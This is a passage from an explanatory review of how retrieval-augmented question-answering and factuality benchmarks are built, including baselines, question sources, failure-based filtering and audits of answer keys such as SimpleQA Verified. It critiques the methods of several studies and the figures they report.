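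The researchers retrained Atlas, a retrieval-based model from 2022, and connected it to WikiChat's copy of Wikipedia, which made it a baseline with the same access. WikiChat led Atlas by 8.5 points, just over a quarter of its lead over GPT-4. This suggests that most of the larger gap came from access to Wikipedia, though the comparison has problems in both directions. Atlas often replied with one short sentence copied from a passage, and it made fewer than half as many claims per turn as WikiChat. Short, safe answers raise claim precision, so the 8.5 points understate how much more supported information WikiChat gave.

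Some of WikiChat's lead over Atlas may come from GPT-4 being a stronger model, since Atlas has only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). WikiChat's LLaMA version, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on examples from the GPT-4 version, is closer to Atlas in size and led it by just 2.3 points. The most informative baseline would have been GPT-4 answering directly from the retrieved passages, without WikiChat's extra checking steps. The study didn't include it, so its results don't show how much those steps contributed.

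The hepatitis C study has better evidence on this point than its headline suggests. Between the baseline and the final system, Kresevic and colleagues tested the same model with the guideline in several formats:

| What GPT-4 Turbo received | Main-text questions | Table questions | Clinical cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 62% | 28% | 20% | 43% |
| The guideline, converted from PDF to plain text | 86% | 44% | 52% | 67% |
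| A cleaned version, with tables as data files | 90% | 60% | 72% | 78% |
| A consistent structure, with tables rewritten as lists | 90% | 96% | 84% | 90% |
| The same, plus prompts explaining the structure | 100% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| The same, plus 54 sample questions and answers | 100% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

Supplying the guideline raised accuracy by 24 points, and better formatting and prompts added another 32. The second row is a same-access baseline, or close to one. Some tables in the original are images, which a plain conversion to text would miss, so part of the later gain may also come from access. The rise from 67% to 99% is the relevant comparison for judging whether reformatting a guideline is worthwhile. The rise from 43% mostly reflects whether a model does better on a document's contents after receiving the document, which is a less interesting question.

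Rao and colleagues used two baselines, both of them GPT-4o without retrieval. One received no instruction about sources. The other received an instruction to refer only to LiverTox, but no access to it. Graders scored every answer from 1 to 5:

| System | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with LiverTox | 4.58 | 4.26 | 4.58 | 4.47 |
| Claude 3 Opus with LiverTox | 4.40 | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.17 |
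| Claude 3 Haiku with LiverTox | 4.30 | 3.98 | 3.08 | 3.79 |
| Mistral 7B with LiverTox | 3.78 | 3.56 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4o, no instruction | 3.64 | 3.50 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, told to use LiverTox | 3.24 | 3.36 | 3.82 | 3.47 |

Accuracy was slightly lower with the instruction to use LiverTox, though the difference was not statistically significant. The instructed model often opened with "According to the LiverTox database" and then gave a wrong score. This could mislead doctors, because an answer that names its source looks more trustworthy. The instruction also didn't make the comparison fairer, since the model still had no LiverTox text to read. LiverTox is public, so the researchers could have given GPT-4o an ordinary search tool or pasted the relevant entry into the prompt. Either would have shown whether their retrieval system does better than simpler ways of supplying the same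 text.

A model that produces no hallucinations is also not necessarily much more accurate. Mistral 7B produced none, but its accuracy score was only 0.14 points higher than that of GPT-4o without documents, which produced several. Rao and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of less than half a point would not matter clinically. A model can take every sentence from LiverTox and still answer badly, for instance by describing the wrong type of injury.

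Both medical teams tried to hide from graders which system had written each answer. This may not have worked in the LiverTox study, because the retrieval systems' answers cited LiverTox sections and the methods section does not mention removing those citations. A grader who recognised these answers might have scored them more generously, even without meaning to.

### Repeated runs and tuning on the test questions

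The percentages in the hepatitis C study are based on 100 answers for each setting, but those answers came from only 20 questions. Kresevic and colleagues asked each question five times, with the model's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies between runs, set to 0.9. The repeats show whether the model answers consistently, but they add little evidence about how it would handle a new question.

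The paper's significance tests nevertheless treat the 100 answers as independent. The increase from 43% to 99% is large enough to be convincing despite this, but the smaller increases are less certain. The increase from 90% to 99%, which the paper credits to the added prompts, amounts to nine more correct answers, which could have come from just one main-text question and one clinical case. Even a perfect score on 20 questions would be compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, by the bound in the previous section.

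The system may also have been tuned to its test questions. The researchers compared five ways of presenting the guideline on the same 20 questions, and the article describes no other questions for developing the format or the prompts. If they revised a prompt after the model failed a test question, the 99% would partly measure how well the prompt fits that question. Nothing in the article shows that this happened. The decision to rewrite the tables, for example, followed a preliminary experiment in which the model extracted information from images of the guideline's tables with only 16% accuracy. But a reader can't rule tuning out, and the same people wrote the questions, helped to develop the system and graded its answers.

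Semnani and colleagues were more careful here. They chose the number of passages to retrieve using a separate development set and trained the LLaMA version of WikiChat on 750 Wikipedia articles that did not overlap with the test topics.

Rao and colleagues collected one answer per question from each system at temperature 0. In the abstract, they accurately report no hallucinations "in this evaluation". But in the conclusion they state that retrieval "eliminated hallucinated responses", which a test of 25 questions is too small to establish.

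### Support from citations reported as factuality

Newer systems search many documents and write long reports, so a single answer key is impractical. Some teams instead check whether a report's own citations support it. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the technology company G42 that explores a collection of documents, chooses its own research questions and writes reports with citations. The team scores these reports on what it calls factuality.

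For each claim, an LLM judge receives only the claim and the text of the source the report cites for it. A claim scores 1 if a cited source fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. A claim without a citation scores 0.3, and one whose source the evaluators cannot retrieve scores 0.25. The report's factuality score is the average over its claims, scaled from 0 to 100.

Under these rules, a false claim earns full marks if the cited page contains the same error. A true claim with the wrong citation earns nothing, while a false claim with no citation earns 0.3. A report with no citations would therefore score 30. In one test, the open-source system GPT Researcher scored 27.6, so its reports would have scored higher without any citations. The score measures faithfulness to the cited sources, so readers can use it to judge how far to trust the footnotes, but not whether the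 claims are true.

A second score, numeric grounding, is based on whether each number in the report appears in its cited sources. It also gives some credit without outside evidence, since a number earns half a point if it appears only in an earlier section of the same report or only in the record of Nomad's own searching and reasoning. An invented figure that appears in three sections could therefore earn half a point each for its second and third appearances.

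Nomad's baselines are much fairer than those in the medical studies. In one setting, Jia and colleagues gave all the systems the same documents: either reports from the United Nations and World Health Organization (WHO) or research papers about AI agents. In the other, all of them could search the web. GPT Researcher also ran on the same OpenAI model as Nomad's main components. The other baseline was OpenAI's o3-deep-research. The factuality scores were:

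| Setting | GPT Researcher | o3-deep-research | Nomad |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN and WHO reports supplied | 27.6 | 74.5 | 50.9 |
| AI papers supplied | 36.1 | 82.4 | 45.5 |
| UN and WHO topics, web search | 47.8 | 72.9 | 59.5 |
| AI topics, web search | 40.0 | 79.4 | 68.2 |

Nomad came second in every setting, by 11 to 37 points. It also trailed o3-deep-research on numeric grounding in three of the four settings. Jia and colleagues report this in their results, but their abstract describes Nomad's reports as more trustworthy than the baselines, which on these measures is true only of GPT Researcher. Because all the systems had equal access, Nomad could lose the comparison. A closed-book baseline would almost certainly have lost to it, because it would have had no documents to cite.

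A misleading score name is easy to fix. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions about Canadian case law, also splits answers into claims and counts how many the evidence supports. It states that the result measures support from the evidence supplied "rather than independent legal correctness". It also checks answers against a reference answer and against the retrieved documents, so a reader can see when the documents support an answer that disagrees with the reference.

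### When agreement with the source is enough

Researchers can defend same-source checking by arguing that some sources are the accepted authority in their field. A doctor who consults a hepatitis C guideline wants to know what it recommends, and a tool that reports this correctly is useful even if the guideline later turns out to be wrong. Kresevic and colleagues cite studies in which adherence to guidelines on screening and managing the disease ranged from 36% to 54%, so easier access to the guidelines could improve care. Rao and colleagues make a similar case for LiverTox, which they call the authoritative, guideline-endorsed resource on drug-induced liver injury. They argue that developers should tie a system to a trusted source before adding less carefully edited ones.

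This is a good defence for questions that the source settles by definition. LiverTox assigns its own likelihood scores, so a model that gives phenytoin a D is wrong whatever other evidence exists. A guideline also defines its own recommended treatments. One hepatitis C question asks for the recommended drugs and duration for patients with a particular type of the virus and no cirrhosis. If the question named the European guideline, an answer would be correct exactly when it matched that guideline.

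The defence is weaker for facts that the source only summarises. Another question is whether cyclosporine interacts with the antiviral medicines used for hepatitis C. The guideline's table is probably reliable, but the answer depends on pharmacology, and new evidence could change that answer while the table stays the same. The European guideline dates from 2020, while the American one that Kresevic and colleagues cite was updated in 2023. A system could match the older document perfectly and still give outdated advice. Rao and colleagues similarly acknowledge that LiverTox does not cover all the evidence or account for newly published research.

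Wikipedia is less authoritative than either medical source, because its statements are not correct by definition and its articles sometimes contradict each other. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a tool for finding these contradictions, and lists WikiChat among the systems that rely on Wikipedia for correct information. When two articles conflict, a chatbot can repeat either one and a grader can find support for it, although at least one of the articles must be wrong.

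Even where the source deserves its authority, the defence supports only limited claims. Kresevic and colleagues can say that their system's answers matched the European guideline 99 times out of 100, on 20 questions that the guideline covers. Rao and colleagues can say that graders traced every answer from their retrieval systems to LiverTox. Both results are worthwhile for a tool that helps doctors consult a reference work. They don't show that the systems are right about the disease or the drug 99% or 100% of the time, and they don't measure accuracy on questions that the source leaves out.

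The defence also affects what counts as a fair baseline. If the aim is to report what a particular source contains, the baseline model should at least be told which source that is. Rao and colleagues told GPT-4o to use LiverTox, but in the hepatitis C study GPT-4 Turbo was not told which source to use. If doctors could give the guideline to an ordinary chatbot, the useful comparison is with a chatbot that has it. In the hepatitis C study, the nearest equivalent scored 67%.

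## Experiments that change where the questions come from

The studies in the previous section took most of their test questions from the source their system read, so it is hard to tell how much this choice raised their scores. Other researchers have compared question sets from different sources.

A question set can favour a system in three ways. If people look at a passage while writing a question, they tend to reuse its words, which makes the passage easy to find. If every question comes from the system's documents, every question has an answer there. And if the builders keep only the questions that one model got wrong, the test is harder for that model than for its rivals.

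### Questions written from the passage

The best-known example is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has about 100,000 questions. *SQuAD* (2016) describes how crowdworkers read a Wikipedia paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the software disabled copying and pasting, but many questions still stayed close to the text. For example, only someone who had just read the paragraph would ask which AAA auto club, other than the Automobile Club of Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide".

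*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues at Google, 2019) started from queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google, such as "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode". The researchers kept a query if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five search results, and an annotator then looked for the answer on that page.

Keyword search does better on one of the two sets, and a learned retriever does better on the other. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A learned retriever converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match, so it can connect "bad guy" in a question with "villain" in a passage. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) compared the two methods on five question sets by the percentage of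 questions answered correctly. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a better learned retriever and measured how often the top 20 passages contained the answer.

| Question set | Writer knew the answer | Writer saw the passage | Correct answers, 2019: keyword / learned | Answer in top 20, 2020: keyword / learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
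| Natural Questions | No | No | 26.5% / 33.3% | 59.1% / 78.4% |
| WebQuestions | No | No | 17.7% / 36.4% | 55.0% / 73.2% |
| CuratedTrec | No | No | 21.3% / 30.1% | 70.9% / 79.8% |
| TriviaQA | Yes | No | 47.1% / 45.0% | 66.9% / 79.4% |
| SQuAD | Yes | Yes | 33.2% / 20.2% | 68.8% / 63.2% |

A team that tested only on SQuAD would have chosen keyword search, which was worse on all three sets of questions from people who didn't know the answer. Once the learned retriever improved, the results changed for TriviaQA, whose writers knew the answer without having a passage in front of them, but not for SQuAD. This suggests that seeing the passage matters more than knowing the answer.

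However, SQuAD's questions also come from only 536 articles, and both teams warn that this makes it a poor set for training a retriever. The effect may be large. Keyword search led by 13 points on new articles, but by less than 2 on questions that Lee, Chang and Toutanova held back from SQuAD's training data, which concerned the same articles as the training questions. Still, the small number of articles can't fully explain keyword search's lead. Karpukhin and colleagues also trained a retriever on only the other four sets, so SQuAD's articles could not have skewed its training. It trailed keyword search by 17 points on SQuAD, though it had never seen questions in SQuAD's style.

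### Machine-written and real user questions

Teams that build RAG systems now often have a language model write the test questions from their documents. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared such questions with real ones for a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs. In a survey, 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

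The machine-written questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. A typical machine-written question asked what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, whereas students wrote things like "Session end date?" Students also asked about class schedules more often, in 27% of their questions compared with 8% of the machine-written ones.

The researchers tested three search settings. Two used a learned retriever, each with different database software, and the third combined a learned retriever with keyword search. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the right page was among the first five results. It includes only the 165 student questions that the researchers could match to a page.

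| Search setting | Machine-written questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Learned, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Learned plus keyword, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The machine-written questions overstated performance by 29 to 37 points. Their larger number doesn't explain the gap, because the combined setting never scored below 82% in 1,000 random samples of 165 machine-written questions. The gap also remained after the researchers accounted for differences in topic.

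Kucia and Gawlik conclude that the ranking reverses, because the combined setting came first on the machine-written questions but not on the students'. The evidence is thin, since a difference of 1.8 points on 165 questions is only three questions. If only the first search result counts, the combined setting is one question ahead of the learned retriever on the same database. It also has the same student scores as ChromaDB on all five of the paper's retrieval measures, which is a surprising coincidence for two different search methods. A safer conclusion is that adding keyword search helped with the machine-written questions and made no detectable difference on the students' questions, though it took longer.

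Even the 54.5% overstates how well the search software works. A quarter of the 165 student questions concerned one page, the academic calendar, and a program that always returned the five most requested pages would also have scored 54.5%. The same program would have scored 23.3% on the machine-written questions.

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether machine-written questions preserve rankings, using four collections of documents. Two came from the software company Pega, where staff had asked internal assistants real questions. The other two were SQuAD and ASQA, which is a public set of ambiguous questions. For each collection, the researchers compared 94 to 100 existing questions with 100 that GPT-4o had written from the documents.

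The first experiment varied how many passages the system retrieved and whether it ignored weak matches, keeping the language model fixed. Rankings of these four settings from the two kinds of question mostly agreed, with Kendall's tau averaging between 0.67 and 0.84 on three measures of how closely answers matched the reference. The second experiment kept the search fixed and compared five language models. The two rankings of the models often disagreed, and on some measures they were closer to reversed than to identical.

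These correlations are rough, because with four settings a single swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. For the real questions in the Pega collections, experts made the reference answers by editing replies from the company's own assistant, which could favour models that write in a similar style. GPT-4o, which wrote the artificial questions and their answers, was also one of the five models. Van Elburg and colleagues recommend machine-written questions for adjusting a system's search settings, but not for choosing its language model.

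*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) tested search systems using a public competition with 51 real queries and 31 written by language models. The systems generally scored higher on the machine-written queries, and those built on GPT models gained most from queries by GPT-4. But the two kinds of query produced similar rankings, with more agreement than in the ​work above. *STCALIR* (2026), a later paper on legal search, reports that rank agreement in this work, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.72 to 0.91.

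A builder can introduce a similar bias through the search software. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) presents a method that retrieves documents and then generates questions from them. The paper acknowledges that the questions could favor systems with a retriever similar to the one that found the documents.

Hiding the documents from the model that writes the questions does not fully solve the problem. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026), Ma, Wanyan and colleagues gave eight language models short descriptions of why someone wanted to search. For a person worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain, a typical human query was "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model's query mentioned prion disease and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms that the traveller might learn only from the search results.

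About 7% of the meaningful terms in the models' queries were prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the description and from every human query on the topic. That share includes two prompts that deliberately exposed material from the documents, but such terms appeared under all five prompts. In a manual check, about two-thirds of the flagged terms were genuine cases. These terms explained less than 2% of the variation in the overall evaluation results, so they can't account for much of a gap like the one in Warsaw.

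### Questions that always have an answer

In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) examined how much a test limited to Wikipedia leaves out. They took the names of 7,919 people, places, products and other things from real conversations with chatbots and found that 52% had no Wikipedia page. They then asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each one and used software to check the claims against pages from a Google search.

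All eight models in the Wikipedia comparison, including two that could search the web, did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops. Each model's score was the share of subjects for which it answered and every claim had support. This is much stricter than claim precision, the share of individual claims with support. On subjects that five leading models all answered, 95% of GPT-4o's claims had support, but only 40% of its paragraphs had no unsupported claims.

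Part of the drop could come from the grading. If the web has less material on a subject without a Wikipedia page, the grader will find support for fewer true claims. When the researchers rechecked claims marked unsupported for 50 subjects, about a fifth to a quarter were not mistakes. They didn't report whether this was more common for subjects without Wikipedia pages. They also removed subjects for which they found no usable web pages, so the set still leaves out some of the hardest cases.

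The Warsaw survey gives newer evidence about coverage, but it did not test whether the chatbot's answers were true. Kucia and Gawlik could not match 157 of the 322 student questions, or 49%, to a page in the chatbot's documents. Some of these needed personal details or live data, and others were too vague. Every question about the academic calendar had a matching page, as did fewer than half of those about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabuses and electives. In the earlier coverage formula, c would be about a half, or somewhat higher if the chatbot could clear up vague questions by asking for details.

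Every machine-written question had a matching page, so those questions couldn't test whether the chatbot would decline to answer when it had no information.

A benchmark built from real questions can still inflate accuracy if its builders discard the awkward ones. In Natural Questions, annotators rejected 14% of the questions as unclear or otherwise unsuitable, and found no answer on the Wikipedia page for another 37%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept all of these because deciding whether to answer is part of the task. Lee, Chang and Toutanova kept only the questions with short answers for their retrieval test. This made sense for comparing search methods, but it meant that every question in the set had an answer.

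Benchmark builders can add unanswerable questions, but these may be too easy to spot. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that a system can recognise the ones in SQuAD 2.0 with little reasoning. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) makes a similar criticism of RAG tests, whose out-of-scope questions mostly ask for simple facts. It proposes generating questions that need several pieces of information, with at least one missing from the documents.

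### Questions chosen because models failed

One way to replace the questions in a saturated test is to run a model on many candidate questions and keep those it gets wrong, as in SimpleQA. This penalises the model used for filtering. Suppose two models each get 20 of the same 100 questions wrong, including 10 that both get wrong. A test made from the first model's 20 errors would give it 0% and the second model 50%, although both scored 80% on the full set.

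In practice the filtering model would usually score above zero on a second attempt, because some of its original errors were due to chance. For the same reason, its original error rate on the selected questions overstates how hard they are.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues selected FactBench's prompts from a million logged conversations between users and chatbots. They kept clear, checkable requests of general interest and then scored the response that each user had originally received. If U is the number of unsupported claims, D the number of undecidable ones and V the number of checkable claims, the score is

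H = (U + 0.5 × D) / √V

The researchers sorted the prompts into three tiers by the strength of the model that had responded, and chose the 1,000 highest-scoring prompts while preserving each tier's share. The Hard tier has 532 prompts from conversations with the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Because the formula divides by the square root of V, it favours prompts that produce long responses. Even with a quarter of the claims unsupported in both cases, a response with 4 claims gives a score of 0.5, while one with 16 gives a score of 1. The half point for undecidable claims also favours requests for opinions. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found words such as "best" and "top" in 16% of the Hard prompts, including one that asked for the strongest countries in a computer game. A model's low accuracy on such a prompt may be due more to the request than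 to the model.

When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested four newer models, claim precision was 69% to 76% on the Hard tier and 87% to 92% on the Easy tier, whose prompts had led weaker models to make errors. This fits the idea that a set built from one model's failures is easier for others, although the tiers also used different cut-offs for how useful a prompt had to be. The choice of prompts changed the scores here, but the four models ranked in the same order in every tier.

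Chen and colleagues at Meta built FACTORY because models had nearly saturated the older test sets. The team also criticises those sets for lacking human verification, although FactBench's builders removed out-of-scope prompts by hand. Some of the older prompts make no sense. LongFact, which a language model wrote from a list of topics, includes a prompt about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494.

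FACTORY's prompts began as questions that language models generated from Wikipedia titles. The researchers dropped questions the models judged unanswerable from retrieved passages and, of the rest, kept only those on which Meta's Llama models had a claim precision below 60%. Human annotators then rewrote or rejected prompts that were ambiguous, speculative or likely to go out of date, and looked for web pages with relevant information. This left 10,156 prompts. A Hard subset contains the 421 on which Claude and GPT models reached a precision of about 50%.

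The researchers then ran six models, all with retrieval, on the old and new sets. People used web search to grade 100 sentences from each model on each set.

| Prompt set | How the builders chose the prompts | Typical precision |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | A language model wrote them from a list of topics | Over 90% |
| FactBench, Hard tier | Users wrote them, and strong models had answered badly | About 85% |
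| FACTORY | Llama models answered badly, and people revised the prompts | About 75% |
| FACTORY, Hard subset | Claude and GPT models also answered badly | About 60% |

These scores are fairly comparable because humans graded all of them. GPT-4o's precision on FactBench's Hard tier had ranged from 57% to 87% across four automatic grading methods, and that difference is about as large as the one between LongFact and FACTORY's Hard subset.

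The scores show that a result above 90% on an older set doesn't carry over to harder prompts. They are less useful for ranking the six models, because the filters put the Llama, Claude and GPT models at a disadvantage against those from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Human checking makes a prompt clearer but doesn't remove this disadvantage, because people checked only the prompts that had already passed the Llama filter.

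To examine why the Hard subset is hard, Chen and colleagues also replaced 100 of its prompts with general questions about the names each prompt mentioned. Without retrieval, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on these than on the originals, but the new questions were still difficult compared with those in older sets. This suggests that both the obscure subjects and the demand for specific details lower the scores.

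### Separating wording, topic and difficulty

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. The Warsaw students wrote shorter questions than Gemini Notebook, but they also asked about different pages, and they may have written more tersely in a survey than they would to a chatbot. FACTORY's prompts differ from LongFact's in subject, length and level of detail as well as in the filtering. The gaps in scores are real, but we can't tell from them how much each difference contributed.

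In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated SQuAD's question-writing procedure with the same instructions and pay, changing only the source of the paragraphs. They gave more than 100 models the right paragraph for each question and had them pick out the answer. They scored the models by F1, which here measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer.

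| Source of the new paragraphs | Average drop for models | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 3.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 points | 3.0 points |

New paragraphs from Wikipedia changed the average score by only 1.5 points, so the repeated procedure closely matched the original. The drops on Reddit and Amazon therefore come from the text itself, not from a change in how people wrote the questions. Models that did better on the original test generally did better on the new ones, so their ranking changed much less than their scores.

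Rahmani and colleagues controlled for the length and difficulty of each query and found that, when people judged the results, systems scored 0.06 higher on queries written by GPT-4, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is some evidence of an effect beyond length and difficulty, but it is based on only 18 GPT-4 queries, and the analysis did not adjust for topic.

A cleaner experiment would start with real user questions and have someone rewrite each one in the words of the page that answers it. The topic and the correct answer would stay the same, so any difference in scores would come from the wording. To test the effect of selecting questions that a model gets wrong, benchmark builders could make a separate set from each model's failures and run every model on every set, collecting new responses from the model whose failures were used. If each model did worst on the set made from its own errors,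 the size of the drop would show how much the selection had distorted the comparison.

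## Audits of answer keys

Even a fair set of questions gives misleading scores if the answer key is wrong. The key's source may be mistaken, or reliable sources may conflict. The fact may have changed since the builders wrote the key, or the question may have several right answers when the key lists only one. A correct key can still lead to wrong marks if the grading instructions are too strict or too lenient. Researchers look for these faults by answering the questions again, comparing the key with more sources and checking the grader's decisions.

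### How OpenAI built and checked SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a useful case because two rival companies have examined it. Wei and colleagues at OpenAI asked human annotators to write questions with a single short answer that would not change over time. For example, "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was too vague because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be correct, so the annotator had to ask which city or which company.

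Each writer linked to a web page that supported the answer, then graded four responses from OpenAI models, most of them versions of GPT-4. The writer could keep the question only if at least one of the four responses was wrong. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers dropped the question if the two answers differed, if the second annotator thought the answer was disputable or could change, or if all the supporting pages came from one website.

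To estimate how many errors remained, the researchers had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the finished questions. An LLM judge marked 56 of these answers wrong. They attributed 15 to mistakes by the judge and 13 to the annotator, who had given incomplete answers or misread a source. The other 28 revealed faults in the test, which gives an error rate of about 3%. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another had conflicting sources, since history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. A third had two right answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in 2014 and 2015.

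This method finds a fault only if the third annotator disagrees with the key. Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and three people who read the same mistaken article would all give the same wrong answer. The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 3%.

Selecting questions that GPT-4 got wrong may also have raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong and GPT-4 is right, its answer is marked wrong and the question passes the filter. Suppose 2% of draft questions have a wrong key, and the filter keeps all of those but only half of the rest. The share with a wrong key then rises to about 4%, although a second annotator would catch some of them.

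Wei and colleagues checked whether the filter had made the test hard only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The questions were hard for other companies' models too, but the comparison doesn't show how far ahead GPT-4o would have been on questions chosen without GPT-4.

### Google's cut from 4,326 questions to 1,000

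Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, describe how they audited the test at Google and kept fewer than a quarter of its questions. They recorded the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step:

| Step | Reason | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | Avoid overrepresenting one annotator's interests | 3,095 | 54.3 |
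| Remove questions with similar meanings | Repetition | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | Repetition | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | Respect publishers' choices | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | Too many dates, people and science questions | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove non-numerical questions with conflicting sources | Ambiguity, or more than one answer | 1,117 | 56.1 |
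| Remove numerical questions with conflicting sources | Sources differ from the key by more than 5% | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of numerical answers | The grader was too strict | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | Leave room for improvement | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first three cuts targeted overlap and made up half of the deletions. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so knowing that one subject could change a model's score by up to 2.7 points. Conflicting sources or ambiguity accounted for only 145 of the 3,326 deletions.

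Those 145 were 12% of the 1,218 questions that remained at that stage, which is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. The two figures measure different things, since a question can have conflicting sources even if its key is right. But the earlier cuts had probably also concentrated the errors. Haas and colleagues preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly according to the key. This would tend to preserve questions with a wrong key, for the same reason as OpenAI's filter. They also corrected some answers instead of deleting the questions, but they don't report how many.

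The original grader required numbers to match the key to the last significant figure. It rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the key gave 2,111,578. The new key accepts anything within about 5%, which is arguably too lenient for a question that asks for the exact number. The margin is about 1% for most medium-sized numbers, and small counts must still match exactly.

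### Why the score hardly moved

Between the balancing step and the last cut, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4, with 2.5 points coming from the removal or correction of doubtful questions and 1.9 from the numerical ranges. Haas and colleagues then deliberately made the test harder by deleting 73 more questions. The scores imply that Gemini had answered about 71 of these correctly, so its score fell back to only half a point above where it was before the audit. This small net rise doesn't mean the errors were harmless, because it also reflects the deletion of easy questions. Had more of those been deleted, the final score would have been lower than the original.

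The audit changed some other models' scores more:

| Model | F1 on SimpleQA | F1 on SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| o3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 |

The ranking changed less than the scores. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models, and only two of the 78 pairs changed order. Claude Opus 4 fell below DeepSeek R1, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell below o4-mini. None of the models could look anything up, so the stable ranking fits the earlier argument that errors in an answer key largely cancel out when no system has special access to the key's source.

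Google had an interest in the result because its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, led both versions of the test, but its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points to 3.3 after the audit. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and Google published the questions and code, so its rivals can check the work.

However, the choice of models for the difficulty filter may have affected the scores. GPT-4o, which was in the filter, lost 3.5 points, and the two Claude models in the table, successors to the one in the filter, lost 4.0 and 4.4. Google also had a model in the filter, but the scores of the three Gemini 2.5 models changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. The new mix of topics could explain part of this pattern. Still, the losses are as large as Gemini's lead over GPT-5, which shows how much an auditor's reasonable choices can affect a comparison. Reducing the test to 1,000 questions also increased each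 score's margin of error from about 1.5 points to 3, if we treat the original questions as independent.

### Current scores

Scores have risen since the audit. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a page that collects published results, lists February 2026 scores on the original test of 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. These models all predate Gemini 4. The scores are for models answering from memory, because with web search they get nearly every question right.

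Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, those errors can account for at most 3 of the 28 points lost by a model that scores 72%, but they could account for 3 of the 5 points lost by a model that scores 95%.

The research organisation Epoch AI runs the test independently, and its results show how much the prompt can affect whether a model answers. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when it received only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI added an instruction to guess, with no penalty for being wrong, and the average share of declined questions among retested models fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI retired the older scores because they were no longer comparable. Its figures are also not directly comparable with Google's, because it reports accuracy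 over all questions instead of F1.

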